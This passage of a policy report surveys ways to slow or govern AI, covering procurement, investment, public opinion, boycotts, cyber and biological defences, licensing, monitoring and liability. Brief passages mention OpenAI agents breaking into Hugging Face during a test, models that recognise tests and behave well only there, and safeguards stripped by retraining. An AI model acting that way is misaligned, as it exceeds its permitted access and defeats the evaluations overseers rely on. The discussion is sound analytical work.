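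In the 1950s, American insurers offered only $60 million of cover per nuclear reactor, far less than a serious accident might have cost. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability. The insurers had identified a real danger, but their refusal to offer more cover led the government to take on the risk so that construction could continue. AI companies could ask for the same help if insurance became an obstacle.

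### Large customers and purchasing rules

Large customers can also set conditions. Nscale, a London start-up, has a $44.6 billion contract to supply Anthropic with computing power. Anthropic may be entitled to cancel it "without liability" if Nscale delivers late, according to Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*. A group of banks or hospitals buying AI could set equally strict terms about safety tests or incident reporting. They can get such terms most easily when another supplier would accept them. Consumers can also refuse to buy, but each spends little, so a boycott depends on public opinion.

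Governments have the most experience with purchasing rules. Under a programme called FedRAMP, companies must pass a security review before American federal agencies will use their cloud services, and many do because the market is large. In July 2025, President Trump applied such rules to the behaviour of AI models by ordering agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. Officials could require tests for dangerous abilities in the same way.

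### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A customer can also use its spending to weaken a company's limits. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company loosened its terms for national security work but continued to ban the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion.

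In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Defense Department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August, a federal judge in California found one supply chain risk designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and ban it from department work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government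 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ban also covers defence contractors when they work for the department. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

The pressure didn't make Anthropic drop its two limits, at least in this dispute. The company could afford to refuse, since the contract was worth less than 2% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The ban on contractors may have cost it more than the contract was worth. A smaller company that depended on government work would have found it much harder to refuse, and other developers now know what a refusal can lead to.

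The appeals court's reasoning may matter beyond this case. The majority accepted that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorised. Safety advocates generally want developers to build in refusals of dangerous tasks, but a military customer may see this as a reason to distrust the supplier. Whether government purchasing makes AI safer therefore depends partly on who writes the rules and what they want. A legal requirement, such as a mandatory test before purchase, would be harder for a later minister to reverse than a contract clause.

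### Would somebody else have paid?

People who worry about AI have to decide whether to invest in it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. He argues that Anthropic could have raised the same amount without safety-minded backers, perhaps on better terms, because well-known AI founders can raise money easily. He thinks the founders chose such backers because they didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy.

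An investor who refuses to fund a company deprives it only of the money that nobody else would have supplied, just as a researcher who resigns deprives it only of the work that nobody else would have done. If other investors would have replaced 90% of the $124 million, a refusal by all the original backers would have cost Anthropic about $12 million. Those who do invest can spend their profits on safety research. Grants from a fund that Tallinn supports rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Tallinn concedes that this policy works badly if dangerous AI arrives soon, because shares in a private company are hard to sell. A public listing would make them easier to sell.

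Critics reply that these investors gave Anthropic credibility as well as money. Their involvement suggested to talented researchers that Anthropic was a responsible place to work, and Tallinn accepts that this may have helped with early recruitment. If the whole community of people worried about AI had refused to invest in, work for or praise the company, it might have lost much of its early support. Investors may also become reluctant to criticise a company they partly own. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest partly to avoid that bias and any appearance of approval.

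Tallinn is probably right about the money, since other companies founded by former OpenAI staff raised large sums from ordinary investors. The critics have a better case on recruitment and reputation, because a few respected people are harder to replace than money. One critic suggested, as a modest improvement, that investors could publish their concerns about a company before buying its shares, so that potential employees would know what to watch for.

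How easily a company can replace an investor also depends on the market. In 2021, $124 million was easy to raise from other investors. In October 2026, OpenAI was billions of dollars short of its original target, and an investor offering $5 billion could have asked for something in return, such as guaranteed access for outside evaluators.

### If the money runs out

A general collapse in funding would slow AI far more than a partial boycott, but it could also hurt safety work. For example, a company might spend $90 million on making its models more capable and $10 million on safety. If its funding halves and it cuts both by half, it spends $45 million on capabilities and $5 million on safety. If an investor instead requires it to spend a fifth of its original budget on safety, safety spending doubles to $20 million and capabilities spending falls only to $80 million.

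A company short of cash might not cut all its teams equally. It may protect the teams that bring in customers and shorten its tests to release products sooner. Independent safety groups would also lose funding, because donors like Tallinn hold part of their wealth in AI companies. But the collapse would give everyone more time before the most dangerous systems arrived. Whether that benefit outweighs the harm to safety work depends on how long the collapse lasts and how much safety research survives it.

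The equipment would also survive a crash. The Federal Reserve compares the current construction with the broadband boom of the 1990s, which ended in a crash, and companies later bought the unused cables cheaply. AI chips lose value much faster than cables, but anyone with cash, including less careful developers, could buy computing power cheaply for a few years after a crash.

A crash might also give governments an unusual opportunity to impose conditions on AI companies. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and others tied to the boom, so officials might decide to rescue some borrowers. Governments can demand a great deal in return, as in 2009, when the US government made General Motors replace its chief executive before giving it more help. A government that rescued an AI company could require independent testing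 or limits on automated research, but only if officials had worked out the terms beforehand, because rescues are often arranged over a weekend.

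## Reputation and public opinion

Investors, customers, researchers and officials all judge AI companies partly by reputation, so a bad one can affect several inputs to AI development at once. But public dislike constrains a company only when someone acts on it by turning down a job, canceling a contract, refusing a permit or passing a law, and some of those decisions take years.

### How disapproval reaches a company

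If people broadly condemn AI progress, Grace expects this to "trickle into myriad decisions" about jobs, company policies and national laws. The speed depends on who has to act:

| Route | Who has to act | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Managers who want the bad press to end | Days to weeks |
| Sales | Customers who cancel or never sign up | Days for one customer, months for a visible loss of revenue |
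| Hiring | Researchers who choose another employer | Months to a few years |
| Permits | Residents and their local council | Weeks to a year |
| Lawsuits | Victims, lawyers and courts | One to several years |
| Laws | Voters, legislators and usually a governor or president | Two years or more |

Bad press changes a company's behaviour fastest when the company has little to give up. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise it or risk losing their shares. Within about a week, OpenAI said it would stop using these terms and release former employees from them. The terms offended the people OpenAI most needed to keep, and it gave up almost nothing by dropping them. Delaying the next model would be a far greater sacrifice, so bad press alone is much less likely to cause a delay.

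Lawmaking is slow even when the public supports it. A California state senator introduced a bill on catastrophic AI risks in February 2024. The governor vetoed it that September but signed a narrower bill a year later, which took effect in January 2026.

A good reputation can also speed a company up, as Anthropic's probably did when it was recruiting its early staff.

### Two technologies that people turned against

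Grace lists human cloning, genetic modification and nuclear energy among the valuable technologies that concern about safety or ethics has held back. But slow progress doesn't prove that anyone held a technology back. As Grace points out, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but even without any campaign against penicillin, nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

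Human cloning became a realistic prospect in February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. Within weeks, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning humans, and dozens of countries later made human cloning a crime. Nearly three decades later, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists.

Law can't fully explain why no respectable clinic offers human cloning, because the United States never passed a federal ban. Congress tried several times but couldn't agree on whether to also ban cloning embryos for research. Poor results and weak demand are part of the reason. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and most people who want children have better options. But companies now clone dogs for about $50,000 each, and Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. A few rich customers would probably pay for a cloned child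 if a respectable clinic offered one. Stigma helps explain why none does, since a doctor who tried it would risk their career even where it is legal.

The restraint has also held across countries without a binding worldwide treaty. In a related case, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the work almost immediately, a court sent him to prison the next year, and China then tightened its criminal law. Grace argues that a fairly small group can maintain a norm if other people fear punishment for ignoring it.

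Nuclear energy is a more mixed case. American utilities began cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, several years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Economics therefore explains much of the early decline. The economics weren't fully separate from public fear, though, since stricter safety rules after the accident made later reactors slower and more expensive to build.

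Austria is a clearer case of public opinion stopping a working technology, because the country had already paid for its reactor. Voters rejected the finished plant at Zwentendorf in a 1978 referendum by fewer than 30,000 votes. Parliament then banned nuclear power, and the plant never opened.

But the restraint didn't spread everywhere. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power and China is building nearly half of the world's new reactors.

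AI resembles nuclear energy more than cloning, because companies and governments expect to gain a great deal from it. Stigma in one country would probably slow that country's developers and leave others free to continue. AI is also harder to contain than nuclear energy, because a model, unlike a reactor, can serve customers on another continent.

### What Americans think about AI

Polls in 2026 show broad support for stricter rules. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes a survey of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC in late September. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed in October.

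| Question and most common answer | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? Too little (Annenberg) | 68% | 80% | 58% |
| Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? Too quickly (AP-NORC) | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Should there be more or less regulation of AI? More (Navigator) | 66% | 74% | 61% |

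Public support for AI safety rules remains high when a question mentions a drawback. In September, 86% of adults said companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and only 9% disagreed, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. These questions don't mention what people might have to give up themselves, such as cheaper services or a lead over China, so support for a law that required such sacrifices may be lower.

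The argument about competing with China may persuade voters less than it persuades politicians. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important goal for the government, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

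Americans' opinion of AI worsened before the most alarming news of 2026. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, after the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the figure was 53%. Such events may influence lawmakers without changing many voters' minds, perhaps because most voters were already worried.

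Broad support hasn't yet produced a federal law, partly because few people choose candidates based on AI. Navigator Research found that AI still ranks behind inflation and the economy. Voters who are worried about AI also have no clear party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. A politician who ignores the issue therefore probably loses few votes, while one who supports strict rules may face well-funded opponents. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against AI regulation, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026).

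### Do boycotts work?

Brockman also gave $25 million to a fund that supports President Trump. The donation helped QuitGPT, a campaign that asks people to delete ChatGPT. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) describes the campaign as youth-led and concerned with OpenAI's power and influence. By mid-June, the organisers said 700,000 people had pledged to cancel.

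The same month, ChatGPT passed one billion monthly users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). The pledges equal 0.07% of that number. If everyone who pledged had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would lose $168 million a year, or about a third of one percent of the $50 billion it committed to compute for 2026. If it cut its compute by that share and would otherwise have expanded at the worldwide rate of 3.3-fold a year, the boycott would delay that expansion by about one day.

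ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market fell below 50% for the first time that June, which supporters could attribute to the boycott. But *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) links the fall to the growing popularity of Google's Gemini, which would have taken customers from ChatGPT without any boycott. No public measurement seems to separate the two causes. People who switch to Gemini also help pay for Google's next model, so a boycott of one company may punish it without slowing AI development.

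A boycott of AI as a whole would require people to give up something they find useful. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs the company Verb, complained that people who say they oppose AI and data centres are "using it", according to TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026). People can use AI and want it restricted without being hypocrites, just as drivers can support speed limits. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 63% of the heaviest users said the government had done too little to regulate AI. This is a reason to expect more from laws than from boycotts.

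Some people may be using AI less. In Annenberg's surveys, the share who hadn't used it in the past month rose from 16% in the spring to 21% in the summer. Students and teachers being on holiday could explain part of the rise, so it would take another survey or two to show a trend.

### Grades and promises

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, has published grades for AI companies' safety practices since December 2024. In the first edition, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and Meta got an F. Two months later, Meta published its first framework for managing severe risks, and by July 2025 Meta's grade had risen to a D.

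The grade probably didn't cause the change. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and other companies had promised governments that they would publish such frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before that summit, so the deadline is a better explanation. Grades may still help an employee persuade a manager, but it is hard to name a company that clearly changed an expensive practice because of one.

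Companies have kept their public promises unevenly. Twenty companies eventually joined the Seoul commitments, and about twelve had published frameworks by the end of 2025. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their voluntary promises to the White House, using only what the companies disclosed. On average, the companies earned a little over half of the available points, but most scored zero on protecting their model weights from theft. Outsiders couldn't tell whether some of those companies had good protection that they kept private.

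Companies also miss deadlines for safety commitments when a product is ready to release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report only weeks later, after critics had complained. Companies can rewrite their promises too. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI had also promised a fifth of its compute for research on controlling superintelligence, but it dropped that promise and disbanded the team that was supposed to use the compute.

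Promises seem to work best when they name a specific act and a date, as the Seoul commitments did. A journalist can easily check whether a framework exists. Checking whether managers follow it under pressure is much harder, and few outsiders have the access to try.

### How much did reputation contribute to Character.AI's collapse?

Character.AI, which let people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, was worth $1 billion in 2023. The next year, Megan Garcia sued the company over her 14-year-old son's death by suicide, and other families later sued too. The company settled five cases early in 2026 and filed for bankruptcy that October, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

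Character.ai's chief executive blamed the company's bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" in a public statement, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In its court papers, the company put more weight on costs. It told the court that its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems, Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

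Legal costs probably explain much less than half of Character.AI's losses. In the first eight months of 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on compute and $19.7 million on staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). That is about $9.5 million a month, while its monthly revenue had never passed $5.3 million. Even with its best revenue and no legal bills, it would have lost $4.2 million a month. It actually lost $8 million to $9 million a month, and the remaining half came from weaker sales and all its other expenses as well as legal costs.

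A bad reputation could also have hurt the company indirectly, for example by scaring away advertisers, staff or investors. Advertisers don't seem to have minded much, since monthly advertising revenue grew from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in 13 months, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026). The founders had left for Google in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued. Many employees later quit because they doubted that the company would survive.

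The effect on investors is the hardest to judge, because nobody publishes a list of those who declined to invest. Most AI companies lose money and survive by raising more. A company facing lawsuits over children's deaths must have found that harder, although OpenAI has raised billions since a similar lawsuit was filed against it in August 2025 over the death of a 16-year-old. Investors may overlook such a lawsuit if they expect large profits, and otherwise treat it as one more reason to refuse.

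Public pressure changed Character.AI's product. About a year after Garcia sued, and long before the bankruptcy, the company stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a popular feature.

The bankruptcy may achieve less. The service had more than 20 million monthly users, and state attorneys general asked the court to ensure that any sale addressed child safety, age checks and privacy (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). A draft sale contract in November contained none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set (Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026)). In December, a buyer won the platform with a bid of just over $32 million. The service will keep running, and its chief executive described the new owner as committed to the company's safety standards (*Character.ai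 Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). A court order could still add conditions, but a new owner with less to lose may care less about its reputation.

None of this affected the frontier. To save money, Character.AI had already stopped developing its own large models and begun adapting open-weight ones.

### When public pressure goes wrong

A company can respond to criticism by improving its image without changing its conduct. Hiring a well-known safety expert, publishing a long framework or funding a conference costs less than delaying a model. Critics can make this harder by asking for actions that outsiders can verify, such as a test by a named evaluator before release. Even an empty promise has some use, because employees and journalists can later hold the company to it.

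Public pressure can also make honesty costly for companies. Suppose admitting a safety problem would cost a company $10 million in lost business, while hiding it would cost $30 million if the truth came out, which has a 20% chance of happening. The expected cost of hiding the problem is $6 million, so the company does better by keeping quiet. Admitting the problem becomes cheaper if the cost of being caught rises above $50 million or the chance of exposure rises above a third. Whistleblower protections raise the chance of exposure, and fines raise the cost of being caught. Critics can help by judging companies that publish nothing more harshly than those that publish bad news. A law requiring every company to report the same things would help more, because no company would then stand out for its honesty.

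People also react most strongly to harms they can see. Between the two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who wanted more regulation of AI rose by only 2.5 points, which could be chance. Data centres are noisy and may raise electricity bills, but the public can't easily see a model getting better at designing a virus.

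Fear of a visible danger can increase a less visible one. When Germany began closing nuclear reactors, fossil-fuel power stations replaced much of the lost electricity. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. AI policy could fail in a similar way if legislators spent all their effort on age checks for chatbots and ignored the theft of model weights.

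But the public also worries about the gravest risks. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Misuse can also be catastrophic, so this ranking isn't unreasonable. Campaigners can also use a visible harm to win broader rules, such as a duty to report serious incidents of every kind.

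AI could become a partisan issue, and then each change of government might reverse the rules. QuitGPT's focus on donations to Trump's supporters probably makes it less attractive to Republicans. So far, however, Democrats and Republicans haven't moved apart. The gap between the shares of each party who thought the government had done too little was 24 points in the spring and 22 in the summer, and the gap on nearby data centres went from 18 to 15. Those changes are too small to show that the parties are converging. Campaigners who want to keep the gap from growing should probably choose demands that both parties' voters already support, such as independent safety tests.

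Campaigners who call for a pause also risk being ignored the next time if nothing terrible happens, so some would rather save their credibility until the danger is closer. In Hear This Idea's 2023 interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace replied that credibility is more like a bet than a fixed budget. Campaigners who turn out to be right gain more of it, and a first slowdown would give governments practice for later ones. Grace also expected ordinary people to be more open to the concern than intellectuals who had already rejected it. The 2026 polls support that expectation, but not yet the hope that open-minded voters will get a slowdown. Campaigners who predict a specific disaster by a specific date could still lose credibility if they are wrong.

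## Release and use of finished models

The independent safety standards that most American voters favour would apply mainly to finished models. Once a company has trained a model, people can still test it, restrict who uses it, monitor that use, hold someone liable for the damage it causes, or strengthen whatever an attacker would target. These measures do not depend on a shortage of any input, and many of them do not restrict harmless uses. But they come late in the process, and some stop working once the model's weights are public.

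### The case for acting close to the harm

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) is the best-known argument for acting at this stage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society as electricity did, over decades and with people in control. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. A similar delay would give institutions time to adapt to AI.

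Their argument about misuse doesn't depend on that forecast. They point out that the same capability can help or harm, and that a model often lacks the information to distinguish the two. In a phishing attack, for example, a criminal gathers personal details from social media, picks targets, sends each one a persuasive email and uses the passwords they give away. The model that writes the email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. Refusing all such requests would make the model useless to honest customers, but accepting them would help the criminal. Email filters, browser warnings and login checks are better places to stop the attack, and engineers have spent decades improving them against human attackers.

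Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people have powerful AI through export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models. A country that relies on nonproliferation has little protection left if somebody leaks the weights. Many resilience measures, such as early warning systems and incident reporting, would be useful even if they are wrong about AI. They concede that others, such as encouraging open-weight models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

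### Stopping a cyberattack

A cyberattack has several stages, and different people can interrupt each one:

| Stage | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker asks a model for help | AI provider | Refuse, look for suspicious patterns, close the account |
| The attacker looks for a way in | Software makers and the target | Fix flaws, take unneeded systems off the internet |
| The attacker gets in | The target | Install updates, require a second login check |
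| The attacker moves through the network | The target | Limit what each account can reach, watch for unusual activity |
| The attacker steals or destroys data | The target | Encrypt data, keep tested backups |

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. But they exploited only known weaknesses, and the NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attacks also produced a lot of unusual activity that defenders could detect.

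The evidence from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is good evidence that ordinary defences work against current AI-assisted attacks, but not that organisations will use them. Many of the weaknesses in their systems come from decades of neglected maintenance, and attackers now find them quickly. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an AI agent only basic instructions, and within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a well-known type of database flaw. The NCSC's evidence also covers only attacks that somebody noticed, and the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

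Cheaper attacks also let attackers make more attempts, so more succeed even if defences are no weaker. Suppose an email filter lets through 10% of phishing messages, browser warnings stop half of those, and a second login check stops 90% of the rest. Of 1,000 attempts, five succeed. If AI lets the attacker make 10,000 attempts, 50 succeed. To get back to five, the defender has to stop 90% of the attacks that now get through. Another layer of defence could do this, provided it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the others.

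Narayanan and Kapoor think AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because software makers can use it to find their own flaws first. Some evidence supports this. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November 2026, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, since autonomous defences aren't yet reliable.

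A software maker can fix a flaw in days, but a hospital may keep using the old version for months. During that time, attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong. Installing every update immediately is also risky, because a faulty one can cause an outage.

The NCSC's reassurance may not last. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December the agency described a new test result as "a significant step up in cyber capability". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the hardest simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. According to the institute, both models did original security research, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the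 models extra access at the start.

The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours. Open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity that autumn, so defenders may have until about the middle of 2027 before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

### Stopping a biological attack

A biological attack would also give defenders several chances to intervene:

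| Stage | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking technical help | AI provider | Refuse, and check the identity of researchers who need an exception |
| Buying materials | Suppliers of DNA and equipment | Check customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences |
| Laboratory work | Laboratories, funders and inspectors | Control access, keep records, report missing samples |
| First infections | Hospitals and public health agencies | Test patients and wastewater for unusual diseases |
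| Wider spread | Governments and manufacturers | Supply masks, clean indoor air, treatments and vaccines |

Narayanan and Kapoor favour intervening when someone orders dangerous materials. They argue that information about biological weapons is already widely available, and that limits on materials work whether an attacker learned from AI, a textbook or a colleague. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that the US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders well. This requirement doesn't bind privately funded buyers, so a law requiring every supplier to screen orders would protect more people.

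The argument that a request's harm depends on context is weaker in biology than in phishing. Millions of people have innocent reasons to want a persuasive email, but very few need help making a dangerous virus spread more easily. A provider can refuse most requests for such help with little effect on legitimate users, and verify the identity of the few scientists who need an answer.

Prevention also matters more for biological attacks than for cyberattacks. A company can restore its data from backups after most cyberattacks, but an outbreak could kill many people before a vaccine is ready. If defences have a 99% chance of stopping each of ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. Safeguards on models that halved the number of attempts would cut this to 4.9%. Alternatively, better screening that stopped 99.9% of attempts would cut it to 1%.

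*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk because AI only has to make an attack easier for a person to carry out. It accepts that their conclusions about resilience could be right even if AI isn't a normal technology. Both sides can therefore support DNA screening and disease surveillance, but they disagree about whether governments should also restrict the models.

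### Tests and licences before release

If testers get a model to do something dangerous before its release, the company can add safeguards, delay the release or cancel it. If the testers fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may not have found the right instructions and tools. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what an actor with particular resources could get the model to do in a given time, since nobody can establish the absolute limit of its abilities.

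Licensing gives pre-release tests legal force, because a company can't release a model until a regulator approves it. China comes closest to this system. Since 2023, it has required companies to register many generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public, although much of the review concerns prohibited content. A general licence for models would require officials to decide how safe a model must be, and large companies could bear the cost more easily than new competitors.

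Governments can also license a particular use. In 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the suspension was a big part of why Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival, Waymo. Regulators could take Cruise's cars off the road, but they can't recall model weights that people have downloaded, so a licence for an open-weight model would have to come before publication.

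### Access and monitoring

A company can release a model gradually. In 2019, OpenAI published small versions of GPT-2 and looked for signs of misuse for nine months before releasing the largest. A company that keeps its weights private can also give security teams early access, so they can fix flaws before attackers get the same model.

Restrictions can also push people towards less visible alternatives. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees used public AI tools their employers had banned. This evidence is about office workers rather than terrorists, but it suggests that a ban works better when there is a convenient, supervised alternative. Gomes also argues that countries with few chips rely on open-weight models to run their own AI, so restricting the models would make those countries more dependent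 on foreign companies.

Providers can look for misuse in customers' requests, but attackers are making this harder. Anthropic's threat researchers found that they could distinguish the most dangerous users by the techniques those users asked about. They expect this to become less reliable as more attackers write software that splits an operation into small requests and links the results. The provider would see the requests but not the plan connecting them, and an attacker could spread them over several accounts.

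A cloud company may see other parts of the operation, and Goemans and colleagues suggest combining several signals. For example, if an automated check finds possible work on a pathogen and the customer's computing use suddenly rises, the company might inspect a limited set of records, unless the customer is a known laboratory with a good explanation. Privacy law and customers' contracts may prevent such an inspection, and it isn't clear that an attacker's computing use would stand out.

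*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already sell or use, but none is adequate against a government that runs the model itself. These tools are therefore much better suited to catching criminals who use a cooperative company's service than to enforcing a treaty. The paper's ratings are mostly one person's judgement, though a second reviewer checked seven of the mechanisms and gave five of them the same ratings.

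### Making someone pay for the damage

Liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm without requiring regulators to specify every precaution. European Union countries must apply a revised product liability directive from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the company was careless. Gomes points out that businesses using modified models can be liable too. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it may not cover a hobbyist who publishes a model with its safeguards removed.

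Liability works best when a victim can trace the harm to a product. The cause is often fairly clear when a driverless car hits somebody, but if a criminal uses three models and a stolen password, a court may struggle to decide how much each company contributed to the harm.

Companies can't pay for the largest disasters. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. But a company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, although society would gain $8 billion overall. For damage on that scale, a government needs rules that apply before the harm happens.

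### Why defences near the harm aren't enough

Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and its safeguards offer little protection. Gomes cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that people can remove the safeguards in minutes by retraining the model on a few dozen examples. Some companies let customers retrain private models through an online service, which creates a similar weakness, but the companies can inspect the training data and withdraw access.

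Controls on chips offer limited protection because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 H100s, but a compressed version can run on one server with eight, or 1/2,000 as many. Running thousands of copies at once would take more servers.

Rules that take effect at release don't cover what a company does with a model before then. They wouldn't have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because that happened during a test. Companies can also use an unreleased model for months to write code and run experiments. If such a model helps build a more dangerous successor or steals data from inside the company, an email filter or a DNA supplier has no chance to stop it.

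The deeper disagreement is about how much time society will have. Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence that important institutions adopt AI slowly. They describe a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like that give hospitals good reason to be cautious. But dangerous uses may spread much faster than careful ones, because criminals don't need a regulator's approval and can keep trying after repeated failures. The security firm CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that it was already tracking dozens of groups that increasingly let AI agents make decisions.

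Narayanan and Kapoor regard the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing its own goals as speculative, because they expect an unreliable system to fail at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that people already give AI access to consequential decisions, that competition rewards speed, and that a single failure could be catastrophic. Trusting AI with important tasks only after it has handled minor ones does protect people from obviously unreliable systems. It protects them much less from a model that recognises a test and behaves well in it, so it would be unwise to rely on early failures as a warning.

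### When tools and longer running do the work

Even when a test was run honestly, its results can go out of date without any change to the model. Goemans and colleagues describe "non-model gains", improvements that come from how people use a model rather than from further training by its developer.

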